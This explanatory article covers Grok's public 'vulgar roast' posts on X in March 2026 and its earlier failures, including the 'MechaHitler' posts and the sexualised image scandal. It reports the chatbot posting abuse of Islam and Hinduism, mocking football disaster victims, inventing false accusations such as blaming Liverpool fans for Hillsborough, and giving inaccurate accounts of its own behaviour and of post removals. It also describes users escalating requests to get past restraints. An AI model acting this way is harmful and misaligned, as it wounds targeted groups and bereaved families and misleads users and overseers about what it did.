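# Grok's "vulgar roasts" on X and the racist posts that followed, March 2026

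## How Grok posted on X, and its earlier failures, up to February 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and since 2024 it has also been part of X, formerly Twitter. In early March 2026, users of X asked it for "vulgar" roasts (comic insult speeches, exaggerated by convention) of politicians and of Musk himself. Within days, similar requests were producing posts that abused Islam and Hinduism and mocked people who had died in football disasters. Chatbots had produced offensive text many times before, but Grok's appeared directly as posts on a large social network, from an account that belonged to the network's owner. The wording of the requests, the model's readiness to comply and the automatic publication of its output may each explain part of what happened, and Grok's record before March bears on all three.

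By February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket business, owned both X and Grok's developer, xAI. xAI's acquisition of X took effect on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (SpaceX, 2026), a filing for SpaceX's stock market listing, gives both dates and treats the deals as transactions between businesses under common control, with Musk on both sides of each. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported that Musk's stated interest in the second deal was building data centres in space. Common ownership meant that X could not blame an outside supplier for what Grok wrote, and that no independent platform decided whether Grok's posts stayed up.

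### Private chat and public replies

People can ask Grok questions in a private chat, where only they see the answer, or by tagging the @grok account in a post on X, where it replies publicly in the thread. xAI lists the "Grok chat assistant" and the @grok bot separately on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze the account in July 2025 after a run of antisemitic posts, while private conversations continued.

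In Britain, an insult that the @grok account posts on X could be subject to regulation even if the same insult in a private chat might not be. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Its duties on illegal material cover a chatbot's output when users share it with each other or encounter it through a search. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator that enforces the Act, explained in February that those duties do not cover a one-to-one exchange that involves neither sharing nor search. Pornographic output has separate rules.

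### Instructions, safeguards and the sales pitch

A system prompt is the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the user's message. Users do not normally see it. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the one xAI published for tagged questions includes the line "You are extremely skeptical". Because the prompt is ordinary text, an operator can change a chatbot's manner without retraining the underlying model, but the effects are hard to predict. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts." The models are still predicting the next word from training data that includes a lot of unfiltered internet content.

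"Safeguard" is the wider term for any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a chatbot from producing or publishing certain content. Training affects what the model tends to write, the system prompt steers it in a particular setting, and a filter can check the finished text. If all of these fail in the private chat, only one person sees the result unless they share a screenshot, but when the @grok account posts it, everyone reading the thread can see it.

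xAI sold Grok partly on having fewer such restraints. The company pitched it as an alternative to the "woke AI" of rivals such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, as Value The Markets' *Musk's AI company scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* recounts. Later it added an "Unhinged" voice mode and a "Spicy" mode for its image generator, Grok Imagine. In its listing documents SpaceX described such modes as "less reserved" and told investors that they might bring regulatory scrutiny, lawsuits and a loss of advertisers, according to PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Musk's own standard, in March 2026, was that anything an R-rated film could show was fine for Grok Imagine. These modes concern voice and images, so they say little directly about the text of a public reply. They do suggest that xAI regarded a certain amount of offence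 as a selling point, which makes it harder to draw the line between a product working and a product failing.

### Three failures in text, May to September 2025

On 14 May 2025 the @grok account began answering unrelated questions, such as ones about business software, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim about attacks on white farmers that courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute. In an explanation reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The account itself also blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's statements about its maker's staff are weak evidence.

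xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. It had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted. Two such changes in about three months point to weak internal controls, whoever made them.

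The next failure is the most relevant to the roasts, since xAI traced it to instructions about tone. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was significantly better. On 8 July the @grok account posted antisemitic tropes and praise for Hitler, and in one reply called itself "MechaHitler". Late on Friday 11 July, xAI published an apology and a technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length. xAI said an update to code upstream of the account had brought retired instructions back into use at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, so it ended at around 3 pm on 8 July. That fits the timeline of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, in which the account called its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" at about 6 pm Eastern time (3 pm Pacific).

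To find the cause, xAI ran what engineers call ablations, taking parts of the instructions out and seeing what changed. It blamed three passages:

- Grok was to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It was to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the response.
- It was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

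According to xAI, these lines led the model to set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and to reinforce leanings users had already brought out, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". It said the tone instruction in particular made the model prioritize matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

On 9 July, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". His account overlaps with the engineers' but shifts some of the blame to users. It also fits the facts less well, because Engadget reported that some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. xAI said it had removed the offending code, so we can't assume the July instructions explain what happened the following March. But they do show that a few lines about tone were enough, at least once, to override the model's other restraints.

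xAI said that, besides deleting the code, it had "refactored the entire system" and would publish the new system prompt. The German broadcaster DW reported a statement in which xAI also said it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Read literally, that describes a safeguard applied before a post is published. But PolitiFact asked xAI what steps it was taking and got no response, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had built a filter, rewritten an instruction or done something else.

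The May remedy also had a problem, because publishing prompts is a useful check only if they are the ones in use. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending the politically correct never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, a process he thought clearly inadequate.

In the same week, on 9 July, a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's content, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Grok had reportedly insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and religious values when asked certain questions in Turkish. Turkish law punishes such insults with up to four years in prison. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) puts the number of posts at about 50, citing the cyber law expert Yaman Akdeniz.

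Turkey's transport minister said that there was no total ban on Grok, though one could follow, and Grok was still accessible in the country when Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) went to press. Turkey restricts a great deal of online speech, much of it ordinary criticism of the government, so the order is weak evidence of how bad the posts were. The timing makes the faulty update a plausible cause, but Reuters could not reach X or Musk, and the statement that Global Voices quoted was only a general one about removing inappropriate posts and banning hate speech.

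In September a Turkish court went further and ordered a block on the whole @grok account, citing national security and public order. The block was not yet in place when bne IntelliNews reported the order in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*.

### The sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026

Regulators got involved because of images Grok produced. Around the turn of the year, users were tagging the @grok account and asking it to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some of the images that users reported elsewhere were of children.

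X first responded at the start of January, when its Safety account addressed a statement to anyone using or prompting Grok in this way. X was still giving the BBC that statement as its answer on 12 January, according to *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026). In mid-January the company's side explained that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes do something unexpected, in which case "we fix the bug immediately" (quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2026). Hacking is hard to reconcile with the scale of the problem, or with users asking for a bikini in plain words.

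By 15 January X had announced measures to stop Grok from altering images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, with blocks that varied by the user's country. Taylor Wessing notes reports that the limits covered public posts but not the Grok assistant, and that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate swimwear images of real people that morning. If those reports are right, X could restrict the @grok account more tightly than the assistant.

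### Investigations open in February 2026

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It was examining whether X had assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, including before making significant changes to the service, and whether X had taken steps to prevent such content and removed it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On 3 February Ofcom said that it was still gathering evidence and that such cases typically take months. It was not investigating xAI, because the way the Act treats chatbots left it unable to pursue the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It was still considering a case against xAI about age checks for pornography.

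On the same day, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2026), opened investigations into both xAI and X's Irish operating company. It asked whether they had used people's personal data lawfully and built adequate safeguards into Grok's design. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry under the EU's data protection law on 17 February. California's Department of Justice was also investigating, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot*. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* reported that French authorities had raided X's Paris offices and that Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed bans. SpaceX later told prospective investors that regulatory action could make it lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns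 that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

The European Commission opened the broadest case on 26 January, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It was investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives sexually explicit images as an example of those risks, so the wording leaves room for other illegal content. An older Commission case against X, from December 2023, covered its handling of reports of illegal content. That case had already led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 over other matters, including deceptive design. The Commission had also sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, some of them about the chatbot's antisemitic posts that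 summer, according to the fuller text of its announcement in IT-Online.

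## The roasts of Musk, Starmer and Netanyahu, early March 2026

People asked Grok for roasts almost as soon as they could use it. When xAI opened the chatbot to X's paying subscribers in 2023, Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, asked it to roast its creator. Grok called Musk a "delicate little flower", suggested he lacked self-awareness and congratulated him on alienating X's users, its advertisers and his own employees, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s own AI assistant Grok roasts him*. In the requests that caused trouble in March 2026, users asked for something "vulgar", a word Musk had been recommending for months.

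### A party trick for the Grok app

B&T's *Musk's Grok Goes Off The Rails* reported that xAI had described an "unhinged" setting on its FAQ page but had not yet released it, nearly a year after Musk began promising it. In B&T's judgment, Grok had until then occasionally sworn or made snarky replies but had not crossed serious lines, especially on politics. The setting was available by 8 March 2025, when the @grok account told users to open the Grok app, go to the voice settings and pick "Unhinged", an 18+ option that shouts and curses.

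In November 2025 a clip circulated of Musk telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that an "epic vulgar roast" from Grok's unhinged mode would "make people really laugh at a party". Manisha Krishnan of the magazine WIRED tried it on colleagues. Grok mocked one of them for wearing corduroy when the person wasn't wearing any, according to WIRED's summary of the test, which is reproduced in the blog post *The Worst Type of “Prompt & Pray” Use Case*. The mistake was harmless, but it suggests that a model asked for an insult may invent a fact to base it on, which for a politician could mean a false accusation of a crime.

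Musk's pitch circulated again on 26 December, when an account called DogeDesigner posted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays*, he also advised people to ask for a vulgar roast of someone, then keep pushing with phrases such as "make it even more vulgar" and "use forbidden words". In effect, Musk was telling people how to get past any restraint in the chatbot's first answer. He had encouraged users to ask for roasts since Grok's launch, according to Ars Technica's *Musk loves Grok’s “roasts.” Swiss official sues in attempt to neuter them* (2026).

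The March requests also used the word "vulgar", so Musk's advice is the most likely source of the format. But the word is common, and there is no evidence that the people who started the trend had seen the clip.

Musk was also describing the use of a phone at a party, with the target and the audience in the same room. In March, by contrast, people typed their requests to the @grok account, and strangers could see the answers. Social Media Today attributed the March posts to unhinged mode, but according to the @grok account's own directions, that mode is in the app's voice settings, which users do not go through when they tag the account in a post. More probably, the ordinary account wrote the roasts simply because users asked for them. In that case, users could get a roast without switching on an adult feature, and other people could see it in the thread without having chosen one.

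### When the format spread, and how far

Harris (2026) described requests for "vulgar" and no-holds-barred comments as part of a "trend growing in recent days" in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, a Sky News report from the afternoon of Sunday 8 March. The trend therefore started a few days earlier, probably in the week beginning Monday 2 March. A Sky Sports report with the same title uses the same phrase, but the two share most of their text and so count as one piece of evidence. Neither report includes the first request or the account that made the format catch on.

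The trend continued after that weekend. On 10 March a Swiss pensioner asked Grok to roast the country's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter. Bloomberg's *Swiss Finance Minister Sues Over Grok’s Sexist Outburst* covers her criminal complaint.

It is unclear how many people saw the best-known roasts. Ars Technica wrote that Grok's user base doubled after the roasts went viral, citing "recent data" that it did not name. It also wrote that Musk's own requests drew millions of views, but that figure combines his requests for roasts with those for bikini pictures.

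The nearest published figures are weaker. *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X*, by the app-tracking company Apptopia, found that Grok's global daily active usage rose 56% in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter, while US downloads rose 29%. A doubling in March might not show in a quarterly average. But the quarter also included the January image scandal, which Ars Technica says also raised engagement substantially, and the roasts can have affected only the quarter's last few weeks. Apptopia also concluded that Grok was mostly building an audience independent of X, so the app's growth is poor evidence of how many people saw a given post on X.

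The famous roasts are also unlikely to be typical. Many public replies from the @grok account get hardly any views. A handful became well known because people shared them, and people presumably shared the most outrageous ones.

### What the replies attacked

The three best-known roasts were of Musk and of Keir Starmer and Benjamin Netanyahu, then the prime ministers of Britain and Israel. Users had asked for them to be "extremely vulgar". The press soon turned to worse posts, and the texts of these three are poorly documented outside X. Neither Harris nor Social Media Today quotes or describes them, so it would be unsafe to say which insult was aimed at which man. There are better records of how Grok wrote about two of the men on other occasions, and of how the word "vulgar" changed its replies.

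In Srinivas's roast of Musk, Grok called Musk a delicate flower and said he had driven away advertisers. The first remark is abuse, but the second is a claim about his business record that a reader could check. Grok used the same mocking tone for both and did not separate the factual claim from the joke.

The claims about Netanyahu are graver. IBTimes UK's *Did Elon Musk Pause Grok AI After It Labels Trump A 'Pedophile'* describes earlier replies that linked him to alleged war crimes in Gaza, in language the article presents as consistent with debates at the International Criminal Court. That court issued a warrant for his arrest in November 2024. He rejects the allegations, and no court had tried him on them by the time of the roasts. "Wanted for alleged war crimes" was therefore accurate in March 2026, but calling him a "war criminal" as fact, as a writer told to hold nothing back will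 tend to do, went beyond any verdict.

The roast of Starmer came only two months after his government had threatened to ban X over the sexualised images. A user had asked for the roast, and there is no sign that anyone at X or xAI chose the target. Still, a company in dispute with the British government was now publishing abuse of the prime minister from its own account.

A later exchange shows how the user's request shapes a roast. On 29 August 2026 Musk publicly asked Grok to roast the singer Billie Eilish for criticising capitalism and "stolen land" while selling perfume and living in luxury. PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026) prints both of Grok's answers. The first was a short, flat paragraph that repeated Musk's points and called them a "clear inconsistency". Musk complained that it was "far too short" and "boring" and asked for something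 "at least a little vulgar, longer and wittier". Grok's second answer, which Musk called "a little better", made the same argument but added a crude pun on the perfume, prices for the bottle ($88) and the house ($14 million), and an instruction to hand over the keys.

Both versions contained the accusation of hypocrisy because Musk had put it in his request. Asking for vulgarity changed the tone, and the longer answer also added more factual detail, all of it supporting the accusation. This was only one exchange, nearly six months after the March roasts and possibly with a different model, but it suggests that Grok will elaborate on an accusation the user supplies, so an accusation in a roast need not reflect any weighing of evidence by the model.

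### The Grok 4.20 beta

xAI was rolling out a beta of a new model, Grok 4.20, in the same period, and it would be easy to blame the new version. The evidence for that is only the timing. Harris, Social Media Today and Ars Technica do not say which model wrote the replies, and a beta can reach some users or products well before others, so its release does not show that the @grok account was running it.

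The events of July 2025 are a reason for caution about inferring a cause from timing. Anyone who saw only the dates would probably have blamed the antisemitic posts on the improved Grok that Musk had just announced, rather than on revived instructions. To settle the question for March, xAI would have to publish its records of which model answered, or someone would have to test both versions with the same requests and the account's actual system prompt.

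### "Only Grok speaks the truth"

On Saturday 7 March, with the trend well under way, Musk posted, "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe." The post does not mention roasts, and Musk may only have been repeating his years-old claim that Grok was the honest chatbot. But users who had watched Grok insult powerful people all week could reasonably take the post as approval, particularly because Musk had told them to ask for forbidden words.

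Users had also seen Musk join in the bikini craze. He asked Grok to put his own face on a doctored picture of the actor Ben Affleck in a bikini, and answered "perfect" when it did. Masnick and Bode recount in *grok*, a page of the technology blog Techdirt, that he warned only later, as the press reported that users were making such pictures of children, that anyone using Grok in that way would "suffer consequences". A user judging by that sequence would expect him to enjoy a trend at first and object once it became a scandal.

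The claim about truth is hard to reconcile with another of Musk's explanations. Before the roasts, Grok had for a time compared him extravagantly well with other people, and The Daily Dot reported that he blamed "adversarial prompting". By that account, Grok praised Musk lavishly when users led it to, and it later ridiculed him when they asked for a roast. The praise and the ridicule can't both be its actual assessment of him. The simpler reading is that its answers followed the requests, in which case a roast of a politician is no better evidence about the politician than the flattery was about Musk.

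### Satire, or accusation?

There is a good case for leaving these three roasts alone. All three men held great power, two of them through public office, and rude jokes about powerful people are an old and useful part of politics. Everyone knows that a roast exaggerates, and the request normally appears just above the reply, so readers can see that someone asked for the abuse. Grok also insulted its own owner, Musk, which most newspapers would not do to theirs.

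American law is permissive toward vulgar satire of public figures. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a magazine parody in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. The court held that public figures cannot win damages for emotional distress over such a piece unless they show that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Other countries protect reputation more strongly, and Von Wyl calls the Swiss minister's complaint a clear break with the American understanding of free speech.

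But the jury found the Falwell parody too absurd for any reasonable reader to take as fact, whereas people do call Netanyahu a "war criminal" and mean it. Users also ask @grok whether things are true, and unlike a stand-up comedian, it answers factual questions in the same voice it uses for roasts. Musk's post told users that only Grok was truthful, which makes it difficult to defend a roast by Grok as comic exaggeration.

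Grok also made accusations without being asked for a roast. Some of the replies in IBTimes UK's account called Donald Trump a convicted criminal, which was correct, since a New York jury found him guilty of felonies in 2024. No court has made a finding that supports the accusation in that article's headline. In another case, a user posted a group photograph and asked Grok to remove "the corrupt leader" without naming anyone. Grok removed Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and posted the edited image without any text, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok prompted by users to troll Trump*.

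Defenders can reply that columnists call politicians corrupt or criminal every day, and that a rule against accusations would mostly protect the powerful. That seems right, but columnists can be asked what they based the charge on, and they can be fired or lose a libel case if they made it up. With Grok, it is unclear whether the user who asked for the post or the company whose account published it would have to answer for it. The Falwell test depends on what the publisher knew, which is an odd question to ask about text that no one at the company read before it appeared. Ars Technica notes that courts have argued for years over whether defamation law covers chatbot output, with little clarity so far.

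The objection is therefore strongest against false claims of fact and much weaker against the swearing, even though users asked for the swearing and it made the roasts famous. Screenshots make the problem worse because they can cut off the request that told readers to expect exaggeration.

The roasts of Musk, Starmer and Netanyahu are defensible mainly because their targets are powerful. But the request wasn't limited to powerful people. A user could replace a prime minister's name with that of a religion or a football club without changing anything else.

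## From politicians to religions and the dead, 7 and 8 March

Over the weekend of 7 and 8 March, users asked the @grok account for the same sort of abuse about Islam, Hinduism, rival football clubs and people who had died in disasters, and the account posted it in public replies. Users also kept requesting abuse about politicians.

Only one of the new posts has a reported time. JOE (2026), a British sport and entertainment site, dates a post attacking Liverpool's supporters to Saturday evening, the same day that Musk wrote that only Grok speaks the truth. JOE published its story at 1:36 pm on Sunday, after Liverpool had complained to X. The Sky News report by Harris followed at 2:40 pm and added posts about Islam, Hinduism, Manchester United and the Glasgow club Rangers. By then the roasts of politicians had been circulating for days. Without times for the religious posts, it is unclear whether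 users turned to football or religion first.

### What Sky News found about Islam and Hinduism

The evidence for the religious posts comes from Sky News, whose journalists analysed Grok's public replies and found some that used profanities about Islam and Hinduism and disparaged both with "racist vitriol". Harris did not print the replies or the exact requests behind them.

Sky did not say how many posts there were or how its journalists chose the replies they read, though it could have done so without quoting any of them. Without a number, readers cannot tell whether there were five or five hundred. The selection method matters because a search for Grok posts containing a particular slur will find only abusive ones, and will miss the mild ones that would also turn up in a reading of every answer to a "vulgar" request on a given day.

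Sky also did not report what share of requests Grok refused, the figure that would best explain the episode. If Grok complied nearly every time, it had no working safeguard against such requests. If it refused 95% of them, the safeguard mostly worked, but so many people were making these requests that some abuse still got through.

Some requests for "vulgar" comments got no response, and Harris thought this might mean that xAI had programmed Grok not to reply to certain terms. The account may also have been slow or overloaded, or X may have deleted a reply before the journalists looked. A posted refusal would be better evidence, but Harris does not mention any.

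Other outlets repeated the finding but added little. Elliott, in *Elon Musk’s Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend*, wrote of "streams of public posts" but gave no number. Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) reported Harris's statement that X was investigating, but the agency could not immediately verify the video in which he made it.

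Greenberg, in *Grok Generating Vulgar Posts and Targeting UK Football in New Trend*, described the remarks as directed at Muslims and Hindus, while Sky had written of Islam and Hinduism. The difference matters because people in free countries often mock religions as ideas and institutions, sometimes very rudely, and there is a respectable case for letting them. Abuse of a religion's followers is harder to defend. Sky's word "racist" suggests that at least some of the posts abused followers, but readers can't tell how many without the texts.

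*Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that Wifredo Fernández, X's head of global government affairs, told a committee of MPs on Monday 9 March that there had been "some unacceptable responses". This is some corroboration, but it is weak evidence about the religious posts because the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, had described the posts as messages to Hillsborough victims. Carroll, also writing for Sky, restated the analysis without adding any figures. Grok very likely posted abuse about both religions, but how much is unknown.

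### Hillsborough and Heysel

The football posts are better documented because reporters printed several of the requests. This kind of abuse, mocking a rival club's disasters, is known in British football as "tragedy chanting", and supporters have done it for decades. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* reports that the managers of Liverpool and Manchester United issued a joint statement against it in March 2023. It also mentions a Liverpool supporter who was banned from matches for three years early in 2026 for chanting about the deaths of two Leeds United fans. Fans who chant do so in person, where others can identify them, whereas the users who asked Grok were anonymous and the abuse appeared under Grok's name.

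On Saturday evening one user asked Grok for "a vulgar post about Liverpool fc especially their fans", told it not to forget Hillsborough and Heysel, and added "don't hold back". Empire of the Kop (2026), a Liverpool fan site, quotes the request from a report by Dan Sheldon of The Athletic. Grok's reply likened the supporters to dogs, according to JOE. *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'* (Vurley, 2026) describes slurs against them and harmful stereotypes about the city. Grok also blamed Liverpool's supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, which the request had not done.

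The accusation is false. On 15 April 1989, a crush on the terraces at Hillsborough, Sheffield Wednesday's ground, killed or fatally injured 97 Liverpool supporters during an FA Cup semi-final against Nottingham Forest. Police had opened an exit gate to relieve a dangerous build-up outside, and many of the fans who came through it went down a tunnel into pens that were already full. David Duckenfield, the officer in command, had ordered the gate to be opened but told football officials that fans had forced it. He admitted at the later inquests that he had lied.

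Those inquests followed the High Court's decision in 2012 to quash the original verdicts of accidental death. In April 2016 the jury concluded, by seven votes to two, that the victims had been unlawfully killed. In answer to a separate question, it found that supporters' behaviour had not caused or contributed to the dangerous situation at the turnstiles. This second finding refutes Grok's claim, whereas a conclusion of unlawful killing would not by itself clear the crowd.

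Greenberg overstates the result by writing that the inquest found police had unlawfully killed the fans. An inquest can't convict anyone, and a criminal jury acquitted Duckenfield of manslaughter in 2019. But that acquittal concerned his own criminal guilt and didn't shift the blame back to the supporters.

Heysel was a different kind of disaster, and the user obscured this by naming the two together. Before the European Cup final in Brussels in May 1985, Liverpool supporters charged at a section of terrace holding mostly Juventus fans. A wall collapsed and 39 people died. A Belgian court later convicted 14 Liverpool supporters of manslaughter, though it also convicted Belgian officials. A post blaming Liverpool fans for Heysel would therefore contain a good deal of truth. JOE reports that Grok referred to the disaster, but not what Grok claimed about it.

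### Munich, Ibrox and Diogo Jota

On 6 February 1958 a plane carrying the Manchester United team crashed at Munich, killing 23 people, eight of them players. Ilsley reports in *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X* that a user asked Grok for offensive content about United's supporters and told it to "really try to offend them". Grok responded with a post about the crash. The post evidently mocked the dead, but Ilsley does not quote it or identify a false claim in it.

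If Ilsley's description of the request is complete, the user didn't mention a disaster, and Grok brought up Munich on its own. But Sports Illustrated writes that users set out to offend both clubs' fans by referring to tragedies, so the full request may have mentioned Munich.

The Ibrox post raises the same doubt. Harris reports that a Celtic-branded account asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers and added "don't hold back". Grok blamed Rangers for the disaster at their stadium, Ibrox, on 2 January 1971, when 66 people died in a crush on a stairway as the crowd left a match against Celtic. The clubs played each other on 8 March 2026, in a Scottish Cup tie that Celtic won on penalties. That match may have prompted the request, but Harris does not say when the account made it.

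Greenberg presents the Ibrox reply as another of Grok's factual inaccuracies, whereas Harris calls only the Hillsborough claim false. Harris was right to be cautious. In 1974 a Scottish sheriff, ruling on a widow's claim for damages, found that Rangers had been negligent. There had been earlier accidents on the same stairway, one of them fatal, and the club had not made it safe. Blaming the club therefore crudely restates the court's finding. Using those deaths to taunt Rangers supporters is still cruel, since most of the dead were Rangers supporters.

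Diogo Jota, who played for Liverpool and Portugal, died in a car crash in Spain in July 2025 with his brother, André Silva. Eight months later, a user asked Grok to "vulgarly roast the brother killer Diogo Jota". The reply accused Jota of murdering his brother, according to Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026). "Murdering" is the magazine's word, and Grok's may have been different. The crash was an accident, and any claim that Jota deliberately killed his brother is false.

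Reason argues that it makes no sense to hold X or Musk responsible for such posts, because Grok is "merely a tool" that writes nothing until a user asks. The Jota post fits that argument well, since Grok repeated an accusation the user had supplied. The Liverpool post fits less well, because Grok added the falsehood to the subject the user supplied. The Munich and Ibrox posts fit worst, if the reported requests are complete, because the users asked only for something offensive and Grok brought up the dead.

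Reason could reply that anyone who asks for the most offensive possible post about Manchester United probably has the Munich air disaster in mind. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to blame the user, but it doesn't clear the company, whose model turned a general wish to offend into a specific post about people who had died.

Liverpool and Manchester United complained to X and asked it to take down the posts about Hillsborough, Munich and Jota. Rangers knew about the Ibrox post, but Harris does not mention a complaint from them. X had deleted some of the posts by Sunday afternoon. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible".

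### Insult, mockery and falsehood

Press reports often grouped these posts together. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts*, for instance, attributes racist insults about religions, a joke about Munich and the false claim about Hillsborough all to edgy humour that went too far. The posts may share a cause, but they do different kinds of harm, and a safeguard that prevents one may miss another.

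Abuse of a religious group targets living people for their beliefs or family background. It often makes no factual claim, so it can't be corrected. Mockery of the dead hurts survivors and bereaved families even when every detail is accurate. The Munich post could have given the right date and death toll and been just as cruel.

A false statement does harm even in polite language. If xAI had filtered every swear word out of the Liverpool post, the claim about Hillsborough would have remained, and readers might have found it more believable. Ian Byrne, the Labour MP for Liverpool West Derby, was at Hillsborough in 1989 and has worked on projects to teach people about the disaster. In Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*, he objected to a platform with such reach spreading "lies and smears". The bereaved families spent decades getting the official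 account corrected, and a Grok post can show the old version to people who have never heard of the inquests.

Grok also made false statements that weekend without being asked for a roast. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), published on 9 March, found that it had repeatedly misidentified a large fire near Glasgow Central Station. When asked about a video of the fire, Grok said it showed Tel Aviv, repeating a user's false caption much as it had repeated a user's false claim about Jota. It also said that a genuine photograph of the blaze was made with AI. Requests for vulgarity therefore probably don't explain all of Grok's falsehoods, though they can explain its insults.

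### Grok's answers to the people who objected

When users objected to the Hillsborough post, the @grok account replied that it was not hate speech under UK law, because hate speech requires stirring up hatred against protected characteristics, meaning traits such as race or religion that the law protects. "Football club fans aren't protected," it added. Whether or not that is correct in law, the argument does not defend the posts about Islam and Hinduism, since Grok itself had listed religion as a protected characteristic.

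Prosecutors in England have pursued fans for tragedy chanting about Hillsborough. In an exchange that referred to those cases, Grok described its own post as different, an "exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter". "Exaggerated" fairly describes the insults, but not the false claim about who caused 97 deaths, which the post presented as fact.

Inside World Football quotes a third defence, in which Grok said it had produced the responses "strictly because users prompted me explicitly" and that it followed prompts "without added censorship". The post ended by denying any "initiation of harm on my end".

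Grok's explanation is not good evidence of how it works, because a chatbot writes an explanation the same way it writes a roast, by producing text that fits the conversation. As Patrick Hall's comments to NPR imply, that is not the same as understanding its own instructions. Nothing suggests that Grok checked any record of how xAI had trained it or what filters were running. The request for a vulgar post was usually in the thread, so anyone reading it could have given the same explanation.

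The events of July 2025 show how such an explanation can mislead. Users' prompts were visible in those threads too, but xAI blamed its own instructions to Grok for the antisemitic posts, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The March explanation, by using the word "strictly", ruled out causes of that kind without any test.

Grok's statement was also unreliable on points outsiders could check. According to the statement, X had removed the posts, but Inside World Football reported on 9 March that some were still visible. Grok's claim to follow prompts without added censorship is hard to reconcile with the unanswered requests Harris saw, unless they went unanswered for another reason.

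Journalists have sometimes given such posts more weight than they deserve. During the image scandal in January, Grok wrote, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the line to Grok but used it as evidence that a fix was under way. The "we" made it sound like a company announcement, but a chatbot can write that sentence whether or not anyone is working on a fix.

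Grok's tone was also unreliable. It disowned its posts in July 2025, but in March 2026 it argued with people who complained. Neither response shows why the abuse appeared. In March, objections did not reliably stop Grok from defending the abuse, and it posted those defences on X too.

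## Why the requests worked and why they spread

Getting the @grok account to abuse a religion or a football club took no technical skill. A user tagged the account, typed a sentence and usually got a public reply within minutes. X or xAI could have stopped the abuse at more than one step between the request and the reply.

### From the tag to the public reply

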